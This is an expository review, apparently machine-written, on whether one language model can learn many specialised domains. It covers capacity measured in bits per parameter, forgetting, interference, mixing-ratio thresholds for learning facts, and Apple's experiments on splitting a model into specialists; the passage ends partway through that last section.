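# Specialised knowledge from many domains in one language model: capacity, interference, forgetting and the evidence on continued pretraining

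## What it means for one model to learn several domains, and three reasons it might fail

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Large models get most of their knowledge from training on this task. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show that predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and that completing a sentence that ends with the author of *A Room of One's Own* depends on the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote it. The same applies to specialised text, so a model that predicts the next word of a pharmacology paper well has learned some pharmacology.

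A domain is a body of text with its own subject matter and vocabulary, such as medicine, law or chemistry. Developers of general models want one model to cover them all, but the results are often uneven. The model may learn one domain poorly from the start, or it may learn chemistry well and then get worse at it when later trained on law. The remedy depends on the cause, so developers need to know the cause before they pay for a larger model, a different order of training or a different choice of texts.

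### One set of parameters for everything

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In the usual design, no parameters are reserved for law or chemistry. Every token passes through the same network, so a training step on a legal text can change parameters that the model also uses for chemistry.

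According to earlier work that *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on, much of a network's factual knowledge is in its MLP (or feed-forward) layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens such a layer to a switchboard with fixed wiring. When the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is strongly active, the wiring may switch on "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss" at once, and thousands of other links run through the same weights.

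In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a small mathematical model to show what this sharing does. They represent the subject of each fact as a vector, its key *k*, from which the network must retrieve the right answer. A training step on a new fact *b* moves the network's internal representation of an old fact *a* by an amount proportional to *k_b* · *k_a*, the overlap between the two keys. The old fact's representation stays put if there is no overlap and moves further as the overlap grows, whether or not the move improves it. Overlap also lets a network apply what it learnt from one case to another, so a design without it would lose much of what makes these models useful.

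Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is next-token prediction on an enormous and mostly general body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on new data, though many papers use the word only for training on examples of a task, such as questions with their answers. When the further training is next-token prediction on, say, medical papers, the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* calls it continued pretraining, because training continues as if the new text came at the end of the old. The base model of any further stage is the model that stage starts from.

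The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The model's loss on a text is the average over all positions, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. For example, if the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token text, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. A model that assigned equal probability to four possible tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If more training raised all three probabilities to 1/2, the perplexity would fall to 2.

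Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the perplexities of two models with very different tokenizers are not exactly comparable. It is also calculated from the average loss over all tokens, and most words in a medical paper are ordinary English. A model's loss on medical text can therefore fall substantially because the model learns the style of medical papers, even if it learns few new medical facts.

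### Never learnt, overwritten, or out of reach

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer about which enzyme breaks down a certain drug. The model may never have learnt the fact, or it may have learnt it and had it overwritten by later training. The fact may also still be in the parameters but not be elicited by the question. We can't tell which of these happened from the wrong answer alone.

If a saved copy of the model from earlier in training answered correctly, the model had learnt the fact, but it may since have lost the fact or only become unable to produce it. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of early research on neural networks, describes a test that can help tell these apart. Hetherington and Seidenberg's "savings" measure timed how long a network needed to relearn what it seemed to have lost. Networks often relearnt the material very quickly,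 which suggested that much of it had survived, though later work found cases in which the material had not survived.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts the models had not encoded from those they had encoded but could not recall. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% with it. Size mattered most for encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while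 recall failures made up a larger share of the errors in the larger models.

Rare facts matter most for specialised domains. Gemini-3-Pro encoded facts from little-read Wikipedia pages almost as often as popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but its direct recall of the encoded facts was 63.3% against 84.6%. Even the little-read Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, and a fact that appears in one chemistry journal may well not be encoded at all. Testing the finished model also cannot distinguish a fact that was never learned from one that was learned and then overwritten.

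Hidden knowledge can even return without the model seeing it again. Palit and colleagues pretrained a transformer, the standard type of language model, on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people only. When the new facts overlapped with B alone, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly eroded. No biography from A reappeared during fine-tuning, so the recovered knowledge must have survived the collapse. When the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily, with no rebound. The collapse came from a shift of all the old representations in one direction, and the collapse disappeared when the researchers subtracted that shift. The slow erosion was real loss, built up from changes to individual facts. A single score taken after training combines this real loss with the recoverable kind, which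 Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already named in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

The simplest explanation is limited capacity. A model's size limits how much information it can store. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites typical figures of 2–4 bits per parameter. If the domains together contain more information than the model can store, it can't learn all of it, however the developers arrange the training.

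A model can forget an earlier domain even when it has enough capacity to hold both the old and the new. When domains are trained in sequence, the updates for the new domain are computed from a loss that leaves out the old one. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define the aim as keeping the summed loss over all stages up to *k* low after stage *k*, although the earlier data are no longer fully available. Replay mixes earlier text into the later training, which adds the old domain back to the loss. Joint training on a mixture of all domains amounts to using replay throughout training.

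Interference occurs when training on one domain makes a model worse at another because the two share parameters. It is called forgetting when the harmful training comes later. As an explanation separate from forgetting and limited capacity, interference means that this harm occurs even when the model trains on both domains together and has spare capacity.

| Cause | Prediction that sets it apart | What would count against it |
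|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Some domains fail even in joint training, and the failure eases as the model grows | A larger model does no better on the same data |
| Forgetting | The order of training decides which domain suffers, and replay helps | The same domain fails in joint training |
| Interference | The harm depends on which domains are combined, even with capacity to spare | Any other domain with as much to learn does the same harm |

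The causes can act together. Marek and colleagues found that replay nearly eliminates forgetting unless the model is close to its capacity, in which case new material has to displace old material.

Interference is the hardest of the three reasons to establish. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates a separate effect for each pair of pretraining domains. Combining code with mathematics or scientific text helped more than the sum of their separate effects, while mathematics with books was the clearest negative pair. The negative pair is consistent with interference, but the paper's explanation is that tokens spent on both "dilute each other", which may mean too little training time rather than conflict within the parameters. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) provides better evidence, from fine-tuning mixtures for specialised fields. In two neuroscience conditions,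 one type of task cancelled most of the gains from the others on two of three reasoning tests, and in some pairs one type helped the other but was hurt by it. The pattern changed with the text but held across two model families and a 53-fold range of model size. If a shortage of capacity were the cause, the effect should have weakened in the larger models. However, those mixtures combined types of task, and whole domains may behave differently.

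### Two comparisons

Most of the evidence comes from one of two designs. In the first, researchers train a joint model on a mixture of all the domains and compare it with separate models trained on one domain each. Because the domains are mixed, their order can't explain a poor result, which suggests interference, too little capacity or too little training.

Comparisons of joint and separate models can show different things depending on what the researchers hold equal. Suppose a joint model has 4 billion parameters and trains on 400 billion tokens, 100 billion from each of four domains. Four separate models of the same size, each trained on 100 billion tokens from one domain, use the same data and about the same compute, since training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. But they have 16 billion parameters in total, so if they perform better, the extra capacity may be the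 whole reason. Four models of 1 billion parameters match the joint model's total but use only a quarter of the compute. To match its compute, each would have to train on four times as many tokens from its domain. Since no arrangement equalises data, compute and total parameters at once, a careful study reports more than one.

The separate models are also at a disadvantage, because each must learn English grammar for itself. If they still perform better than the joint model at equal total parameters and equal compute, then combining the domains has hurt the joint model. If the joint model performs better, the domains may still interfere with each other, with the benefit of what they share outweighing the harm.

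The second design compares an adapted model with its base model. The two have the same size and architecture, and usually the same tokenizer, so the difference comes from the extra training. The comparison shows whether that training raised scores in the domain and whether it lowered them elsewhere. It cannot show whether knowledge that seems lost is gone or only hidden. It also cannot show whether the gain required domain text, since any further training might have helped. Testing that requires a control model trained for equally long on other text. Nor does the comparison show what would have happened if the domain text had been in the training mixture from the beginning.

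### From addition sums to domain-adapted models

Forgetting was the first of the three causes to be clearly demonstrated. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the 17 that involve a two. According to French, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and later authors also call it catastrophic forgetting. In a second experiment, with lists of word pairs, the network easily learnt both lists when it practised them together, so it had enough capacity for both. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in other networks, and adding units did not fix it.

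These networks had no prior training and learnt arbitrary lists. French also reports work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain. Later learning then no longer caused catastrophic interference, because the new items resembled what the network had already learnt. A pretrained language model is much closer to that case, which is one reason not to apply the 1989 figures to it.

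The modern practice of adapting a language model to a domain owes much to *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020). They started with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in masked words, whereas today's models predict the next word. They trained four copies of it further, each on one pass through a large body of text from a single domain: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks from its domain. The gains were largest where the domain's text differed most from RoBERTa's original training data. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on classifying why computer scientists cite one another, but stayed at 93.9 on sorting news by topic.

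As a control, the researchers also tested each task with a copy of RoBERTa adapted to an irrelevant domain, such as a reviews model on biomedical tasks. These copies scored below unadapted RoBERTa on five of the eight tasks, level with it on one and above it on two. The largest drop, from 86.6 to 76.4 on detecting partisan news, was measured on only 65 test articles, so its size is less reliable than the general direction of the results. The two tasks that improved were both in computer science, which suggests that some of the gain from adaptation there came from extra training of any kind.

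An appendix gives the loss of each adapted copy on text outside its own domain. Fifteen of the sixteen losses are higher than RoBERTa's, and one is unchanged. The biomedical copy's loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers but rose from 1.08 to 1.69 on news. It did not rise on computer science papers, the domain nearest its own. These results are consistent with forgetting, which would be expected because the copies were trained without replay, although loss alone cannot show how much of the old knowledge was beyond recovery. Because each copy was adapted to only one domain, the experiment did not test whether one model could hold knowledge from all four.

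## Facts that are never learnt: biographies mixed with web text

Whether one model can hold the knowledge of several domains depends first on its total capacity. Nobody can say how many bits of knowledge a set of medical papers contains, so researchers measure capacity with invented text, for which they can calculate that number exactly.

### Counting bits

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun at random and put them into English sentences. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, there are about 2^47.6 combinations, so recording one person, excluding the name, takes 47.6 bits. No pattern links one detail to another, so a model can get them right only by memorising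 them.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many of these bits a trained model had stored by adding up its loss on the tokens that carry the details, ignoring the filler around them. For each person, this loss is about 47.6 bits if the model has learnt nothing and zero if it gives every correct detail a probability of 1. The amount stored is the difference between 47.6 bits and the model's actual loss. They counted names in a similar way, then summed the stored bits over all the people and divided by the number of parameters.

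When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, mostly in varying wording, models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, and the Llama and Mistral architectures did about as well as GPT-2. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so they had stored the facts in a usable form. With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

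In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens rather than English. The total a model stored rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These constants depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

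Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size. They tuned the training of very small models much more thoroughly and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. The part of the network outside the embedding table, which holds one vector for every vocabulary item, then had to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. But every invented entity had its own row in that table, and in the largest test the table made up 99% of the parameters. When all parameters are counted, the models in the six largest tests held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, very close to the 2024 figure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which parameters to count, and the 2-bit rule still holds for the total, at least up to 49,920 facts, the most tested.

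At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 250 to 450 megabytes, and this ceiling also limits how much later training can add. The lower figure would cover the details of about 42 million of the invented people, again without their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters would be enough for English Wikipedia and English textbooks together. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and they assume each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. Even if their estimate is several times too low, the largest current models should have room for any single specialised field. But a model may fail to learn the facts when its training data mixes them with other text.

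### Junk text and source labels

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a mixture in which one token in eight came from a useful set of biographies. The other seven were junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model could learn next to nothing about any of them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than a model given the same 100 exposures without junk. With longer training, the shortfall against that same junk-free model fell to threefold after 300 exposures and 1.3-fold after 1,000. When the junk instead described only 1,000 people again and again, the model learnt the useful facts as well as it did without junk.

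Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one by putting one special token in front of every useful biography. They did not tell the model what the token meant. They compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org and suggest labelling all training text with its source.

Others have since tried this on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's address in front of it and found that a meaningless code computed from the address worked equally well, with a score of 56.7 in both cases. The benefit seems to come from grouping documents of the same origin, whatever the label means. But the labels have to be specific. With detailed labels, a model in *Beyond URLs* (2025) performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained one did after 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Labelling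 every chemistry paper "chemistry" might therefore do very little. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that labels improved performance on artificial languages when the context was long enough for the model to infer the information a label would have given. A short factual question may not be long enough. The gains on real text were also in general benchmark scores rather than in recall of rare facts.

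### Near zero, then a jump

A model can learn almost nothing useful from junk biographies, but it can keep improving on web text more or less indefinitely. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) therefore mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of more than a trillion tokens of educational web pages. They trained models from Pythia, a family made for research, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

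Each biography had five random details. The mixing ratio *r* is the share of training tokens that came from biographies. Training repeats the biographies many times because there are few of them, but it never completes one pass through the web text. At a ratio of 0.1, a run of 32 billion tokens goes through 320,000 biographies about 100 times. The model is tested on completing sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only an exact match counts as correct. Random guessing scores 0.44%.

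These are the average results of three runs with 70-million-parameter models, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

When a fifth of the training text was about these 320,000 people (a ratio of 0.2), the model did no better than guessing. It had enough capacity to store their details, which come to about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model can hold about 140 million bits.

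For models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached about 80% at 0.4. Model size also has a threshold. When Gu and colleagues fixed the ratio and increased model size, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose quickly to above 60%. This threshold size was smaller at higher ratios. They saw the same pattern in the ratio for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs lasted only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens and used 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, so the evidence for larger models is weaker.

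To test whether the models only needed more training, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, repeating each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy stayed near zero. The 410-million-parameter models provide a clearer comparison. They learnt most of the facts from about 100 repetitions at a ratio of 0.4, but practically none from about 200 at 0.2. Learning depended on how densely the facts occurred in the training text, and more repetitions could not make up for low density.

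The transition is less abrupt when measured in training time. As the ratio fell, the 70-million-parameter models took longer to reach a given accuracy. The time rose in proportion to 1/*r* at first, then much more steeply below a ratio of 0.4. At 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. So the experiments can't prove that a model below the threshold would never learn the facts, only that it would need extremely long training.

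Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added exercises on a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Accuracy stayed low until the mixing ratio or the model was large enough. Above the threshold, a model that had seen fewer than 5% of the possible problems solved 60% of the test problems, so it had learnt a procedure and not just memorised answers.

### The knapsack argument

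A model can fail to store facts that appear thousands of times in its training data, even when it has room for them. Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and training minimises the total loss, so capacity goes wherever it reduces that loss most.

Suppose that one more megabit of capacity would lower a model's total loss by 3 units if it went to web text and by 2 if it went to biographies. All of it goes to web text. Web text has diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns are learnt first. In a larger model, which has already captured more of those patterns, the next megabit might lower the loss by only 1.9 units if it went to web text, so it goes to biographies instead. The millionth random birth date lowers the loss by as much as the first, so all further capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all.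 A small increase in size therefore turns a model that has stored none of the facts into one that has stored most of them.

Let *M* be the model's capacity in bits, and let *p* be the frequency of each fact within the biographies, which is the same for all facts.

Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the loss on biographies by *p*. Since biographies make up a share *r* of the training text, the total loss falls by *r* · *p*.

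For web text, Gu and colleagues assume the power law researchers usually find, in which the loss is a constant plus *A*/*M*^*a*. Here *A* is another constant, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the loss falls as capacity grows. One more bit of capacity then lowers the loss on web text by *a* · *A*/*M*^(*a*+1), and the total loss by (1 − *r*) times that amount.

The facts are worth storing once their gain exceeds the gain from web text:

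*r* · *p* > (1 − *r*) · *a* · *A*/*M*^(*a*+1)

When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, so dividing by *p* shows that the threshold, the smallest mixing ratio at which the model learns the facts, is proportional to 1/(*p* · *M*^(*a*+1)).

Gu and colleagues prove a theorem about the best possible learner with a given capacity. Below a critical capacity, its loss on the facts equals that of a learner that has learnt none of them. Once its capacity exceeds the critical value by the total number of bits in the facts, it has learnt them all perfectly. Between these two points, every additional bit of capacity goes to the facts. The facts can therefore go unlearnt even when the whole set would easily fit in the model.

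Gu and colleagues fitted the power law to their own models and found *a* to be about 0.283. Doubling the capacity then lowers the threshold by a factor of 2^1.283, or about 2.4. If a domain had to make up 2.4% of the training text for the smaller model to learn its facts, about 1% would be enough for a model twice the size. By the same rule, a fact that is ten times rarer needs a model about six times larger.

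Of the three causes, this failure counts as limited capacity, because it eased as the models grew and the shuffled mixture rules out an effect of order. However, the shortage was in the capacity left over after the models had used some of it for web text. The theory can't show whether interference also played a part, because it assumes that the two bodies of text share no information and compete only for capacity.

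The theory doesn't cover the junk experiment either. With 200,000 useful people, each came up about 70 times as often as each junk person. An ideal learner would have stored the useful people first and lost nothing. The 20-fold loss must therefore have come from slow learning, which fits the finding that further training recovered most of it. Two models can thus score equally low on a domain when one needs more training and the other needs more parameters or a higher mixing ratio.

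### How well the prediction holds

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more frequent than others. They divided 10,000 people into 100 groups, with frequencies that fell steeply from group to group, and mixed the biographies into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size, they went from the most frequent group to the rarest and found the first on which accuracy dropped below 80%. The threshold frequency fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The theory had predicted 1.283, which is a good match given that the prediction was derived only from the loss on web text.

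The main experiments fit the formula less well. The 410-million-parameter models were 5.9 times larger than the 70-million-parameter ones and were trained on four times as many biographies, so each fact was four times rarer. According to the formula, the threshold should have fallen from a little above 0.25 to a little above 0.1, but it was between 0.3 and 0.4. This is possibly because the theory describes a fully trained model, while the 410-million-parameter models were trained on each biography at most about 200 times in the runs that failed.

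Gu and colleagues note a rival explanation, which Chang and colleagues suggested in 2024. A model may fail to learn a fact because it forgets the fact between one encounter and the next. Forgetting would also produce a threshold frequency, and the threshold would fall with model size because larger models forget more slowly. If each update causes some forgetting, larger batches should help, because they put fewer updates between two encounters with the same biography. But in a control experiment with the 70-million-parameter models, accuracy was slightly higher with smaller batches, which is some evidence against this explanation. The near-match of the exponents also favours the knapsack argument, because the forgetting account doesn't predict a particular exponent. Neither result is conclusive, and both mechanisms may be at work.

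For real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions whose answers come from Wikidata. Nobody knows how often each fact occurs in the training data of Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 or Gemma-2, so they used the page views of the matching Wikipedia article instead. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. Within each family, this threshold generally fell as models got larger, roughly following a power law, though the slopes differed between families. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall of real scholarly references also depends on model size and on how common the topic is.

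The relationship between model size and PopQA accuracy is loose. Gu and colleagues used a line through 30 models to estimate GPT-4's size from its accuracy, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. PopQA therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its exact size. It also can't show a jump, since accuracy might fall gradually from popular to obscure facts.

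### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

A developer can cross the threshold by raising the mixing ratio, but this leaves less training for everything else. In the 410-million-parameter models, a ratio of 0.3 lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by about 2 points, and the models still learnt nothing about the biographies. The developer can also change the frequency *p* of each fact, another quantity in the formula.

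One way to make each fact appear more often is to remove other facts. If half of the biographies are removed and the mixing ratio stays the same, each remaining fact appears twice as often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million model at a ratio of 0.2, where the full set of 1.28 million biographies had produced 0.4% accuracy. With a random quarter of the biographies, accuracy over the whole set rose to 23.5%, so the model had learnt more than nine in ten of the facts it still saw. Accuracy reached 37.5% with half of the biographies and 39.8% with 56%, but fell to 1.2% with 62.5%. The best result came just below the threshold at which accuracy collapsed, so a developer who doesn't know where the threshold is would do well to stay some way below it.

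The other way is to state the facts more briefly, which Gu and colleagues call compact knowledge mixing. They tested it on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases. They continued pretraining a partly trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model on these biographies mixed with the Pile, an older general collection of text, and then asked it for people's birth dates. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, the model learnt slowly. Keeping only half of the people made it learn about 4 times as many birth dates. The compact method kept everyone and added short entries with only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries amounted to 10% of the original text, the model also learnt about 4 times as many dates, and at 30% it learnt about 20 times as many. The overall mixing ratio didn't change, but each fact now appeared about three times as often in a given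 number of tokens.

These large relative gains started from a small number, so they don't show that the model learnt most of the dates. The method hardly reduced general ability any further than ordinary continued pretraining did. Continued pretraining on the untouched biographies lowered the average benchmark score from 57.6 to 56.0, and with the compact entries it was between 55.6 and 55.8. But short entries leave out explanations. A table of drugs and doses, for example, can make the doses easier to learn, but it doesn't contain the reasoning that a pharmacology paper gives for them.

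Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, similarly find that when a training set holds more facts than a model can store, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity would allow. The gap widens when some facts are much more common than others. Their method uses the training loss to choose which texts to drop, leaving fewer facts with more even frequencies. With this method, a model with 110 million parameters learnt 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the text.

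### From invented people to real domains

All the invented facts in the main experiments are equally common and similar in form, which helps to explain why so many of them cross the threshold together. Birth dates were still harder to learn than the other details, probably because a date combines a day, a month and a year. At a mixing ratio of 0.4, the 70-million-parameter models got 17% of the dates right, against 41–51% of the other details. A real domain is much more varied. A pharmacology collection mentions aspirin thousands of times and some experimental compounds once, and it contains mechanisms and arguments as well as isolated facts. Each of these has its own threshold, so the model would learn them one after another as the mixing ratio rises, and its average score in pharmacology would climb gradually. Gu and colleagues expect the same, and argue that the threshold still applies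 to each fact. If so, a smooth curve for a whole domain is no evidence against the theory, but the theory is also hard to test on real domains.

The assumption that the domains share no information is less realistic. Newspapers and health websites also mention drugs, so the web text makes many medical facts more frequent in the mixture. A model that has learnt some chemistry also needs fewer bits to store a new compound, because it can predict part of the description. Basareh and colleagues found a simple version of this effect. A smaller model could learn the same number of facts when some followed from others, for example when "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling". Both effects should put the real threshold for a specialised field below the theoretical one, most clearly for fields that resemble the rest of the training text. Arbitrary facts found only in specialist sources, such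 as case numbers or melting points, are most like the invented biographies.

Model size matters even more. If the exponent of 1.283 held from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 7,000. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, but it suggests that a large general model would easily learn the common facts of a domain that makes up a small fraction of 1% of its training text, and might miss only the rare ones. Fractions of that size are normal. Gu and colleagues point out that in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model family, less than 5% of the tokens came from knowledge-dense sources and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia.

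The threshold also affects how developers choose their data. They often test a mixture on small models first because testing at full scale would cost too much. If the small model is below the threshold for legal texts, adding them will appear to do nothing, and the developer may leave them out of a large model that would have learnt them.

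## One model against sixteen: Apple's split-training experiments

When one model has to cover every domain, a developer can raise one domain's share of the training text only by lowering the others' shares. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) compared one jointly trained model with sixteen copies, each specialised in one domain, that together used the same training compute. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches so far. The copies usually performed better, but they also had sixteen times as many parameters in total, so it is hard to tell why.

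### Train one model, copy it, specialise

The researchers took about 400 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, and cut them into passages of up to 2,048 tokens. A small separate model turned each passage into a vector that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm then sorted passages with nearby vectors into 16 groups of similar size. The domains in this experiment are therefore these groups, rather than subjects labelled by people, such as medicine or law.

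The researchers first train a single seed model on text from all the clusters. They then make 16 copies of it and continue pretraining each copy on one cluster alone, with no exchange between the copies. A router compares the text of each incoming question with the centre of each cluster and sends it to the copy for the nearest one, which handles the question by itself.

If the seed trains on *D* tokens and each of *K* copies trains on *D′* more, the total is *D* + *K* · *D′*. Each copy is the same size as the joint model, so equal totals mean equal compute. Suppose the budget is 320 billion tokens and the seed uses half of it. Each of the sixteen copies then gets 10 billion tokens from its own cluster. Continuing to train the joint model on the remaining 160 billion tokens would give it about the same amount from each cluster. For any one domain, the joint model therefore also trains on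 150 billion tokens from the other fifteen clusters, and the comparison shows whether those tokens help or harm.

### Two phonebooks

The first test used a task from *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024), in which a model memorises a phonebook of random names and numbers and then has to give the number for a name. Seto and colleagues made two phonebooks of 80,000 entries each, with six random letters for a name and 22 random digits for a number. They trained a model with 12.9 million parameters on both books, then split it into two copies and trained each copy on a different book. Across runs, they varied when they split the model and whether the books shared none, half or all of their entries.

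When the books were identical, more shared training was always better, because splitting divided the compute between two models learning the same numbers. When the books shared half their entries or none, average accuracy in runs of 100,000 steps was highest with 20–40% of the compute in the shared phase, and it fell to zero as the shared phase grew longer. Runs of 200,000 steps showed a similar pattern, except that copies that split early, even at the first step, also learnt both books perfectly.

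The timing of the split changes how many updates each copy gets but not how often it sees each entry, so repetition can't explain the peak. If the books have no entries in common, half of every shared step goes to each book, and an entry comes up equally often wherever the split falls. In a run of 100,000 steps, however, splitting at once gives each copy 50,000 updates, while splitting after 30,000 steps gives it 65,000. The shared updates can teach what the books have in common, such as the format of an entry and how to look up a number by name, but after a late split each copy has too few steps left to learn its own book.

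Seto and colleagues attribute the fall to capacity, because the two books together hold more information than one model can memorise. They don't calculate this, but the biography experiments' figure of 2 bits per parameter can be used for a rough estimate. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so a 22-digit number carries about 73. One book then needs 5.8 million bits and two need 11.7 million. Seto and colleagues don't report how the model's 12.9 million parameters are divided, but a standard transformer with 6 layers and a width of 256 has about 12 × 6 × 256², or 4.7 million, in its layers. The remaining 8.2 million would fit an embedding table for 32,000 tokens, of which a phonebook made of letters and digits uses only a few dozen. Counting only the layers, at 2 bits per parameter, the model would hold 9.4 million bits, which is enough for one book but not for two.

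A shortfall of a fifth can bring accuracy down to almost zero if a number counts as correct only when every digit is right. Jelassi and colleagues scored numbers this way, and the Apple test presumably does the same. If the model spread the shortfall evenly, it would lack about 14 bits for each number and would get fewer than one in 10,000 completely right.

The estimate is fragile, though. Books that share half their entries contain 120,000 different numbers, or 8.8 million bits, which should just fit, yet accuracy collapsed on those books too. If the model also learns which names exist, at roughly 13 bits each, the total rises to 10.3 million bits and no longer fits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured on random strings, even two separate books would fit, so slow learning would have to explain the failure. Testing a larger model would have helped to decide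 between these explanations, but the paper reports only one size.

### When to split

For real text, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of models with 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It predicts the loss *L* on a domain *k* for a model with *N* parameters, after *D* tokens of shared training and *D_k* tokens from that domain alone:

*L* = *E_0* + *E_Δ* + *A*/(*D_k*^*a* + *c* · *D*^*b*) + *B*/*N*^*κ*

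*E_0* is the loss that would remain after unlimited specialised training of an infinitely large model, because no model can predict text perfectly. The last term is the loss from too few parameters. The term with *A* is the loss from too little training. Both kinds of tokens reduce it, at rates set by the exponents *a* and *b*, and *c* determines how much the shared tokens count.

The remaining term, *E_Δ*, is the extra loss of a model that has to cover every domain:

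*E_Δ* = *E_p* · 1/(1 + (*N*/*N_s*)^*g*) · 1/(1 + (*D_k*/*D_s*)^*h*)

This term approaches its maximum, *E_p*, for a very small model with no specialised training. It has halved when *D_k* reaches *D_s* and keeps falling with further specialised training. It is also smaller for larger models. Because of this term, the formula predicts that a joint model of fixed size will have a higher loss than a specialised one, however long it trains.

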